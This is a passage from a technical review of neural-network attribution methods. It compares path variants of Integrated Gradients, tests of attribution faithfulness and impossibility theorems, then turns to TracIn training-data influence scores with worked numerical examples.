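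Guided IG's path can also stray far from the straight line. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues make the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the line. With enough anchors, Guided IG becomes almost the same as IG.

"Guided Integrated Gradients: An Adaptive Path Method for Removing Noise" compared attribution scores with human-drawn outlines of the object, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Inception v2 on ImageNet, with a black baseline and 200 steps, the AUC was 0.655 for IG and 0.712 for Guided IG. An edge detector, which ignores the network and uses only the image, scored 0.610, not far below Guided IG.

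For a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, tested on 165 retinal images, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and the edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors it scored 0.863, so Guided IG beat IG on these images only when anchors kept its path near the straight line.

### IG²

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds the path backwards from the input and creates a new baseline in the process. The user picks a reference, a real example from another class. The algorithm compares the network's activations for the input with those for the reference, usually in the second-to-last layer. It then makes a small change to the input's features that brings the two sets of activations closer together, and repeats.

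The point the path reaches after a fixed number of steps becomes the baseline. Each feature's score is the sum, over all steps, of its slope times its change. This takes about two gradients per step, one to find the path and one to score the features. Zhuo and Ge also average over several references, which multiplies the computation.

On ImageNet with the Inception-v3 network, IG² had an AUC of 0.805 against human outlines, compared with 0.536 for IG and 0.599 for Guided IG. These figures combine the effects of a new path and a new baseline, but Zhuo and Ge separated the two effects on images of semiconductor wafer defects.

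| Baseline and path | AUC against expert outlines | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| New baseline, straight line | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| New baseline, new path | 0.849 | 0.898 |

Nearly all the improvement in AUC came from the baseline. The path mattered more for the insertion score, which rises when the highest-scoring pixels quickly restore the network's prediction.

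### The path of least resistance

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) introduces Geodesic IG, which treats distances as longer where the gradient is large and looks for the shortest path. When there are few features, the algorithm samples thousands of points and links each to its nearest neighbours. It weights each link by its length times the average size of the gradient along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the chain of links with the lowest total weight from the baseline to the input, and the method integrates the gradient along that chain.

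Images have too many dimensions to cover with sampled points, so the algorithm instead starts with the straight line and repeatedly adjusts its points to avoid steep regions without straying too far from the line. The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward steep regions, but the text describes a penalty. The algorithm took about 840 seconds per image, compared with about 5 for Guided IG and 1 for IG.

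The image version of Geodesic IG was tested on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, with a ConvNeXt classifier. One measure was how far the predicted probability fell when the highest-scoring pixels were masked. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, IG 0.21, Guided IG 0.20 and a random ranking 0.16. No confidence intervals were reported, so it's hard to know how much of the difference would remain in a larger test.

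The theory behind the method is less convincing. Salek and Enguehard propose that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the absolute change in output, and claim that a path achieves this exactly when it is a geodesic, the shortest path by their measure. A linear function refutes this. For $2x_1 - x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, every path gives scores of $2$ and $-1$. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1. The property is also not obviously desirable, since $x_2$ lowers the output and a user would want to know that.

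The theorem and the algorithm also measure a path's length differently. In the theorem, length is the total amount the output rises and falls along the path. On all three paths at the start of this section, the output rises from 0 to 4 without ever falling, so each has length 4. The sampled-point algorithm assigns them different lengths, about 4.9 if $x_1$ moves first, 7.3 if $x_2$ moves first and 4.2 on the straight line.

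### What happens to linearity

All of these are path methods, so they satisfy the dummy axiom and, apart from numerical error, completeness. Blur IG and Spectral IG also satisfy linearity, because their paths depend only on the image and the baseline. Guided IG, IG² and Geodesic IG do not, because their paths change with the model.

For example, Guided IG gives scores of $(1.1, 0)$ for $x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1$ when the input moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. At the start, the slope is 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first and its score is 0. Then $x_1$ moves with a slope of 1.1, so its score is 1.1.

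When Guided IG scores the two parts separately, the slopes for $x_1x_2$ are tied, so both features move together and get 0.5 each. The scores for $0.1x_1$ are $(0.1, 0)$. The sum is $(0.6, 0.5)$, the same as IG gives for the whole function. Guided IG gives $x_2$ no credit for the whole function, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output from 1.1 to 0.1.

The second term can be much smaller and still have this effect. With $0.001x_1$ in its place, the scores are about $(1, 0)$, and with $0.001x_2$ they are about $(0, 1)$. The two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.001 between the baseline and the input, but the models get opposite explanations. With 20 anchors, the scores in each case are much closer, at about 0.52 and 0.48.

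This matters to a developer who compares two versions of a network. If a pixel's score changes, the network may use the pixel differently, or only the path may have changed. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave this property for further study. Salek and Enguehard say that their method keeps all of IG's axioms, but they don't discuss linearity.

IG² can also break implementation invariance, because its path depends on internal activations, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. Zhuo and Ge redefine the axiom so that it applies only to networks whose activations also match. If a user builds the path from the output layer instead, the original axiom holds.

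### Are the gains worth it?

Kim and colleagues' results for ImageNet allow a comparison across methods. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Keeps linearity | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | No | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| IG² | No | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Blur IG | Yes | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | Yes | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

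The two best methods in the table both preserve linearity. The methods that don't preserve it were also less reliable on the other datasets. Across all nine settings, Guided IG and IG² each scored below plain IG three times, Blur IG did once, and Spectral IG never did. On photographs of flowers with ResNet18, IG² scored 0.019, compared with 0.177 for IG.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of Spectral IG with IG is good evidence that the path affects insertion and deletion scores. It is unusually well controlled, because both methods used the same baseline and the same number of steps. The results give little reason to think that a path has to depend on the model to improve these scores. However, Kim and colleagues developed the method that scored best, so an independent test would be useful, and it's debatable how well insertion and deletion tests measure faithfulness.

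Spectral IG or Blur IG seems better than Guided IG for producing a less speckled attribution map of a photograph. If the scores must divide a number, such as an insurance premium, the straight-line path is easier to defend because the insurer would not have to explain why two interchangeable features with the same value received scores of 0.28 and 0.72.

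## Testing whether the feature scores are right

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms to experiments because a bad test result can come from the altered data used in the test, from the model or from the attribution method. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, IG gave credit to parts of the leaf as well as the butterfly. A test that measures how much credit falls inside a box around the butterfly would give IG a lower score for this, even if the network does use the leaf.

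A method can satisfy every axiom and still mislead people who read its scores. Methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a specified change to the input. The change must also be valid, which for hidden words means that the model was trained on texts with hidden words. Most tests of IG check the first condition but have difficulty meeting the second.

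### Deleting and inserting features

Many comparisons of baselines and paths used deletion or insertion tests. A deletion test tracks the network's confidence in the label as a filler replaces the highest-scoring pixels, and an insertion test tracks it as those pixels are restored. IG usually did worse than the newer methods, although their developers ran most of the comparisons.

Both tests use only the order of the scores. A method that gives two pixels scores of 10 and 1 gets the same result as one that gives them 2 and 1, so neither test shows whether the scores divide the output correctly.

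A bigger problem is that a photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

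### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues built this second step into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested.
2. Replace the top 10% in each image with the average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster.

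They ran this on three large collections of photographs, using IG with a black baseline and 25 steps. IG, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at finding the informative pixels. Two methods that combine the scores of 15 noisy copies of the image, one by averaging the squared scores and the other by taking the variance of the scores, did much better than random. Averaging the scores without squaring them did worse than using a single copy.

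IG also did poorly in tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that IG was poor at finding important pixels despite satisfying its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when pixels were deleted according to their IG scores, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone.

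However, ROAR favours some kinds of map over others. The 2021 paper found that one method did better after its maps were smoothed, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. When ROAR deletes the scattered pixels that IG's speckled maps rank highest, a new network can fill the gaps from their neighbours, but a blurry map makes ROAR delete a whole patch.

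A more basic objection is that the retrained networks are not the network IG explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend retraining with an experiment on artificial data. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and they tested a ranking that deliberately put those four last. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed high until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

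Their formula for the data suggests a different reading of this result. All 16 features contain the same source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative ones to estimate the noise and subtract it. For example, if $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the same noise, the best model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Deleting $x_2$ would make predictions substantially less accurate, even though $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. ROAR therefore measures which features hold information that a new model couldn't get from the other features. That is useful for deciding what data to collect, but a low ROAR score doesn't prove that IG misdescribed the original network.

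### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare the maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone debug the network.

Guided backpropagation failed this test because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. The plain gradient passed. IG's result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. When it did, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When the signs were ignored, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out a bird in the map of a network with many random layers.

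Adebayo and colleagues got similar results when they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. The signs of the IG scores changed, but the outline of a handwritten digit remained visible in the map.

Black pixels can explain this pattern, because they always score zero against a black baseline. Suppose 80% of an image is black and two networks give unrelated scores to the rest. Ignoring signs, the rank correlation between their maps is about 0.98 because the zeros are in the same places. If the signs are kept and are random, the correlation is 0. Users should therefore display positive and negative scores in different colours, and should not take a recognisable outline as evidence that the network has learned anything.

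*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on tasks designed to control for this. Passing is weak evidence that the scores are right, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass too.

### Models with a planted answer

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses designed tasks with a known answer. Some of the images contain both a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, so a good map should highlight a different object for each. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did this. That result doesn't carry over to IG, whose scores also depend on the baseline, as Arras and colleagues found in their own benchmark with known answers.

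On such tasks, the dummy axiom guarantees that if a network ignores the shape completely, IG gives a score of zero to every pixel that belongs only to the shape, whatever the baseline. But a trained network may ignore the shape only approximately, in which case its response to half-darkened images can still give those pixels nonzero scores.

Knowing the planted answer is also not enough to determine how to divide credit within the object that matters. We know the whole function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but at $(1, 3)$ IG's $(1, 0)$ and the Shapley value's $(1/2, 1/2)$ can both be defended.

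### Tests on language models

Deletion tests on text have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs, and results vary with how the tester removes a word. *ICE* (2026) measured gaps of up to 44 percentage points between removal methods. It also compared each deletion with random deletions, and in 18 of 56 English set-ups the scores were "anti-faithful", meaning the highest-scoring words mattered less than random ones.

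*ICE* reports strong results for IG on encoder models, a type of language model mostly used for tasks such as classification. It left IG out for models with 7 billion or more parameters because of the memory required. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran four faithfulness tests on six language models but didn't test IG. IG's good results on smaller models are therefore weak evidence of how well it works on large ones.

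*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes IG in deletion and insertion tests on Llama and Mistral models. The paper's own method came second and third in the deletion tests and did slightly worse at insertion. The paper's explanation is that the method spreads credit over many words, so a little noise can change their order. This may be self-serving, but it's a fair warning about tests that use only the ranking of words.

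Long answers are also harder to test, because a model asked for a biography may write much the same text after the relevant source sentence is deleted if it learned the facts in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that this prior knowledge limited the measured effect of deletion for every method tested. It also reports that methods based on matching words did better when the test rewarded shared words.

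Some testers measure the probability of the original answer instead of letting the model write a new one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this after deleting whole sentences. Its method of combining scores into a graph did better than the ordinary method in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. The way a tester combines scores over a long answer can therefore affect the result even when the attribution method stays the same.

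### What the impossibility theorem assumes

All of these tests concern particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about complete, linear methods. These include IG and SHAP, a popular set of methods based on the Shapley value. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

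The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed slightly from its current value. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether raising or lowering some figure would help, a problem called algorithmic recourse. A hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The user must choose between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", using only the attribution scores.

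One of the theorem's three premises is that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. This is usually true of a black image. With a distribution of baselines, only some of them need to lie outside the range.

The class of possible models must also be rich enough that behaviour near the input doesn't determine behaviour further away. For any local behaviour, the class must contain models that match it near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

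Finally, the method must be complete and linear. "Linear" is narrower here than in the earlier axiom. It means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. Completeness then fixes that score as the function's value at the input minus its value, or average value, at the baseline, so the score contains no other information about the function.

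Functions of one feature are enough to show the consequence. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the user cares about values between 1.5 and 2.5.

| Function | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 2 | IG score |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | Output rises | 1 |
| $\min(x,\ 3 - x)$ | Output falls | 1 |
| $\max(x/2,\ 3 - 1.5x)$ | Output rises | −2 |

The first two functions have the same score but respond in opposite ways. The first and third have scores of opposite sign, even though they are identical throughout the range that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their premises, every combination of local behaviour and score occurs in some model.

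Suppose the user answers "rising" with probability $q$ on seeing a score of 1. The answer is right with probability $q$ for the first function and $1 - q$ for the second. Someone who ignored the score and said "rising" with probability $q$ would do exactly as well. This is what "no better than random guessing" means in the theorem. Looking at scores for more features doesn't help, because the models can be chosen so that the other features have no effect.

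This example also applies to Guided IG and the other model-dependent paths, even though they don't satisfy linearity. For a model that uses only one feature, completeness and the dummy axiom are enough to force that feature's score to equal the change in output. The plain gradient at the input does separate rising from falling here, since it is $1/2$ for both rising functions in the table and $-1$ for the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to small enough changes, but this guarantee doesn't extend to larger ones.

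### How often the scores mislead in practice

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no rule for reading IG scores works for every model in the class, but a rule could still work for most of the networks that people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1. This condition is too broad to guarantee that error rate. For $n = 2$, with baselines of 0.9 and $-0.9$ equally likely, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time. With 0.9 as the only baseline, which also meets the condition, it is wrong less than 1% of the time.

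Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. To find the true answer, they moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range and recorded the output. IG and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case, both for recourse and for finding features with little effect. On the tabular data, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better. On the images, every method performed about as well as guessing, so those results don't show a weakness specific to IG.

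IG's poor performance on recourse may come partly from the test's use of a high score as a reason to raise the feature. For the function $f(x) = x$ with a baseline of 0, an input of $-1$ scores $-1$, although raising $x$ raises the output. One of the two baselines in the tabular experiments was the average input, so many features were below their baseline and had this problem. The other baseline set every feature to its minimum, which avoids the problem, and generally gave better results. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline would correct the sign here, but the theorem would still apply.

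Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing how a feature affects the output by running the model on altered inputs. By their formula, five random trials that change one feature by up to 0.05 have a 92% chance of detecting an output change of 0.01, if the output can't change faster than the feature does. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance.

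### Later theorems and the uses that remain

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, both of which IG satisfies, don't allow a user to infer local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe it as making a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that its own impossibility results are more worrying because they apply to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, and proves a positive result for such scores. For the product $x_1x_2$, the pair gets a single score, so the joint effect doesn't have to be divided between the two features.

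*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart that reverses the order. In a simulation using SHAP scores for tree-based models, the order flipped close to half the time. A ranking from one model is therefore poor evidence about which of two such features matters more in the world.

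The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still allows several uses of IG. An insurer can use the scores to divide a premium among features, relative to a stated baseline. An engineer can use them to find something suspicious and then check it by other means, as happened with the chemistry network. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score gives the exact effect of returning that feature to its baseline.

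For any model, if the integral is accurate, a nonzero score means that the output depends on the feature somewhere on the line between the baseline and the input. An auditor who finds a nonzero score for postcode therefore knows that the lender's model uses postcode. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative slopes along the line can cancel.

### When a small change in the input changes the scores sharply

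Users may also want similar inputs to get similar explanations. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn study this using Lipschitz continuity. A score is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed number $K$, moving the input a distance $d$ never changes the score by more than $Kd$.

They show that IG can fail this requirement when a network contains ReLU or max operations. Their example is equivalent to $F = |x_1 - x_2|$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. At the input $(1, 1.01)$, the straight line from the baseline lies where $x_2$ is larger, so the slope and score for $x_1$ are both $-1$. At $(1, 0.99)$, the line lies where $x_1$ is larger, and the score is 1. The output is 0.01 in both cases and both sets of scores pass the completeness check, but the score of $x_1$ jumps by 2. Moving the two points closer to $(1, 1)$ from either side doesn't shrink the jump.

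The jump occurs because the baseline and both inputs lie on or very near the same kink. With a baseline of $(0, 0.5)$, the line to the second input crosses the kink only near its end, and the scores of $x_1$ for the two inputs are $-1$ and about $-0.96$. Kinks that the line merely crosses usually cause no jump. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that sharp changes can happen but don't estimate how common they are in trained networks.

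Such a jump can reflect a real change in the model's behaviour rather than a fault. A slight increase in $x_1$ lowers the output at $(1, 1.01)$ and raises it at $(1, 0.99)$, so the score's change of sign is accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a related theorem by Fokkema and colleagues, who prove that methods whose scores change continuously can fail at recourse near a decision boundary, where the recommended direction of change should switch.

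For smooth models, Lundstrom and colleagues give a guarantee. If the slope for a feature never exceeds $M$ in size, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feature has a range of length $r$, then its IG score is Lipschitz continuous with

$$K \le M + \frac{r}{2}L.$$

For $F = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, both $M$ and $L$ are 2, so the bound is 3. With a baseline of 0, the IG score is $x^2$, which never changes faster than 2 per unit, so the bound is correct but a little loose. Replacing a ReLU with a smooth curve makes the guarantee apply, but a curve that follows the ReLU closely bends sharply at the kink, so $L$ is large and the scores can still change almost as abruptly as before.

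## TracIn: crediting training examples along the training run

Integrated Gradients requires the user to choose a baseline and a path. TracIn requires neither choice, because the untrained parameters serve as the baseline and the training trajectory serves as the path. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) therefore classes TracIn as a dynamic estimator, which uses gradients from throughout training. Static estimators, such as influence functions, use only the final model.

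TracIn scores are specific to one training run. If a developer retrains the same network with the examples in a different order, the parameters follow a different trajectory, and the same example can get a different score.

### From the exact drop in loss to a usable score

TracIn scores a training example $z$ by its effect on the loss for a test example $z'$, which can be any example whose prediction the user wants to explain. Garima and colleagues begin with the idealised form, in which training uses one example per step and that example gets the credit for the change in the test loss:

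$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $w_t$ is the list of parameters before step $t$. Training examples with positive scores are called proponents of the test example, and those with negative scores are called opponents. Completeness holds exactly, but computing the scores requires either knowing the test example during training or replaying the whole run for each new test example.

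The next step replaces the measured drop with an estimate from gradients. A training step on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Multiplying this change by the slope of the test loss gives

$$\text{drop in test loss at step } t \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z').$$

The dot product is positive if a small step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. The TracIn score of $z$ is the sum of these products over all the steps that used $z$. These scores no longer satisfy completeness exactly, but the error in a single step shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

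Most training uses minibatches, and Garima and colleagues see no obvious way to divide an exact drop in loss among the members of a batch. Suppose one example would move a parameter by $u$ and another by $v$. If the loss is curved, its change contains a term in $(u + v)^2$, and the part with $uv$ belongs to neither example alone. The first-order estimate has no such term. For a batch of $b$ examples, it is a sum of $b$ parts, and each example's part is

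$$\frac{1}{b}\, \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

These parts add up to the estimate for the whole batch, so the split adds no error of its own.

Replaying every step would still take too long. Developers usually save checkpoints anyway, and TracInCP uses the gradients at $k$ of them, where the parameters are $c_1, \dots, c_k$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(c_i, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(c_i, z).$$

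This approximation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also introduces error by replacing the gradients at each visit with those at the next checkpoint.

The published formula leaves out the factor $1/b$. That doesn't affect the ranking of the examples, but for a network trained in batches of 1,000, the scores would add up to about 1,000 times the estimated drop in loss.

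### A training run of two steps

In a simple example, the model is $f(x) = wx$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, and training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The first training step uses example A, with $x = 1$ and correct answer $y = 1$. The second uses example B, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. The test example is the same as A, so its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w - 1)^2$, which starts at 0.5.

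At $w = 0$, the gradient for A is $-1$, so the step raises $w$ to 0.1 and the test loss falls to 0.405. The gradient for B is then 0.1, so the next step lowers $w$ to 0.09 and the test loss rises to 0.41405. A's exact credit is therefore 0.095 and B's is $-0.00905$.

The first-order estimate uses a test gradient of $-1$ before A's step and $-0.9$ before B's. A gets $0.1 \times (-1) \times (-1) = 0.1$ and B gets $0.1 \times (-0.9) \times 0.1 = -0.009$. With a single checkpoint saved at the end, the test gradient is $-0.91$ for both.

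| Calculation | Credit of A | Credit of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact changes in loss | 0.095 | −0.00905 | 0.08595 |
| First-order estimate (TracIn) | 0.1 | −0.009 | 0.091 |
| One final checkpoint (TracInCP) | 0.08281 | −0.00819 | 0.07462 |

The first-order total is about 6% too high. In each step the estimate exceeds the true drop by half the square of the distance $w$ moved, which is 0.005 for A and 0.00005 for B. Because the loss curves upwards, the estimate overstates how much A lowered the test loss and understates how much B raised it. The checkpoint total is about 13% too low, because the test loss is less steep at the end of the run than it was when A was used.

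If we reverse the order, training visits B first, at $w = 0$. The model already gives the right answer for B there, so B's step changes nothing and its exact credit is 0. TracInCP, with one checkpoint at the end, still gives B $-0.009$. Garima and colleagues regard ignoring the order as an improvement in a sense, because the order changes from run to run anyway. They also suggest reading the formula as an estimate of what the example would have done if training had visited it at each checkpoint. On that reading, a user can score examples that were never in the training data.

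### The experiments of 2020

Garima and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and checked whether TracIn could find them. They trained a network on the correct labels, then gave 10% of the training images whichever wrong label that network considered most likely. Training on the altered data reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

They ranked the training images by self-influence, the score that an image gets when it is also the test example:

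$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert \nabla \ell(c_i, z) \rVert^2.$$

A wrongly labelled image is an outlier, so its gradient tends to be large. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% for a random ranking. The figure was less than 50% for both influence functions and representer points, a method that divides a network's class score among the training examples.

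In 2020 this was good evidence that TracIn could help people clean up a dataset. But the test covers only part of the method, because self-influence depends on the length of one example's gradient and doesn't compare the gradients of different examples. Self-influence also can't be negative, so the test doesn't show whether TracIn can distinguish proponents from opponents.

The network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was small enough to calculate the first-order estimate at every training step. Across 100 test images, the estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. This suggests that the estimates capture the relative sizes of the changes well, but it doesn't show that their scale is right, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were doubled.

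The TracIn paper also gives examples from other data, without treating them as tests. For a photograph of a church, the opponents included castles. For a chameleon, they included a closely related lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. In a model that sorted Wikipedia entries, the strongest opponents of the entry for the politician Manuel Azaña were three artists with political connections, one of them a singer whose father was a politician.

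Before making these lists, Garima and colleagues removed the training examples that the model misclassified. Those examples had such large gradients that they were strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples.

### Checkpoints, layers and projections

Checkpoints are most useful where the loss is falling steadily. Garima and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from the end, when the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Using several checkpoints is better than using one, because a network learns different things at different times. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there.

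People often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, according to Isonuma and Titov (2024) in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*. This discards the trajectory and reduces TracIn to one dot product. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even with more checkpoints, the choice of which ones to use can make the scores less accurate. They also list errors that compound along the trajectory among the field's unsolved problems.

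Another way to save computation is to use only the parameters in the last layer, as Garima and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The last layer of a classifier usually multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix of weights. The gradient for that matrix is $g h^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so the dot product for two examples splits into two much shorter ones:

$$(g h^\top) \cdot (g' h'^\top) = (g \cdot g')(h \cdot h').$$

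For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of 2 million. The formula also shows that two examples have a strong last-layer influence on each other if the layer receives similar inputs for both and the errors in its outputs are similar.

Random projection reduces the storage needed for gradients in networks with many parameters. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix $G$, which has $d$ rows and one column per parameter, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. This compresses the gradient to $d$ numbers. The dot product of two compressed gradients equals the dot product of the originals on average, and its random error shrinks as $d$ grows.

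Garima and colleagues compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The compressed training gradients can be stored once and reused for every test example. Standard nearest-neighbour software can then find the strongest proponents without comparing the test example with all 1.28 million training images.

### Large gradients and other optimisers

Isonuma and Titov cite Barshan and colleagues for the finding that a few outliers with very large gradients get too much influence. Suppose the test gradient is $(1, 0)$, and two training examples have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 100)$. The dot products are 1 and 10, so the second example scores ten times as high, although its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the test gradient.

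The usual fix is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. The scores become 1 and about 0.1. This produced a better ranking in Isonuma and Titov's experiments. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on four small datasets and found by retraining that the dataset that mattered most for a test task was the one with the same kind of question and the same answer format as the task. The last-checkpoint cosine ranked that dataset first in both experiments. Ordinary TracIn and the unnormalised last-checkpoint score both ranked a dataset with a different answer format above it.

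However, normalised scores no longer estimate how much each training example changed the test loss. Under plain gradient descent, a small step on the example with gradient $(10, 100)$ would lower the test loss about ten times as much as a step on the other example. The cosine instead shows which training examples push the parameters in the direction most similar to the test example's. It cannot find wrong labels by self-influence, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.

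TracIn's formula also assumes that the parameters move along the gradient, which isn't true of Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam rescales the step for each parameter according to the recent size of that parameter's gradients, and carries over part of earlier steps. On the first step, it moves every parameter by about the same distance, and the gradient determines only whether each one increases or decreases.

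TracIn's dot product can give a score the wrong sign when the model is trained with Adam. Suppose the training gradient is $(3, -1)$ and the test gradient is $(1, 2)$. Their dot product is 1, so TracIn treats the training example as a proponent, and plain gradient descent would lower the test loss. But Adam's first step is proportional to $(-1, 1)$, which changes the test loss in proportion to $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the loss rises and the example is an opponent.

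Garima and colleagues say that the first-order formula should change to match the optimiser, but they expect TracInCP to keep its form. They trained their own house-price model with Adam. Isonuma and Titov suggest that the cosine is the right score for a single Adam step. This is only loosely correct, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately instead of dividing the whole gradient by its length.

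An exact treatment would multiply the test gradient by the parameter change that Adam made, but that change is difficult to divide among the examples. Adam's scaling depends on all their gradients together, and an example continues to affect the parameters in later steps that don't use it.

### Which layer to use

A dot product over all the parameters is a sum of dot products over the layers, so leaving out a layer leaves out its share of the credit. Scores computed from only the last layer therefore don't add up to the drop in loss, even approximately. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found that for text classifiers these scores often don't rank the examples well either.

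Yeh and colleagues explain this by cancellation. If nearly every training example uses a parameter, some examples push it up and others push it down. Each push adds to an example's score, but the parameter ends up almost where it started and contributes little to what the network learned. They measure cancellation by dividing the total length of the separate pushes by the distance the parameters actually moved.

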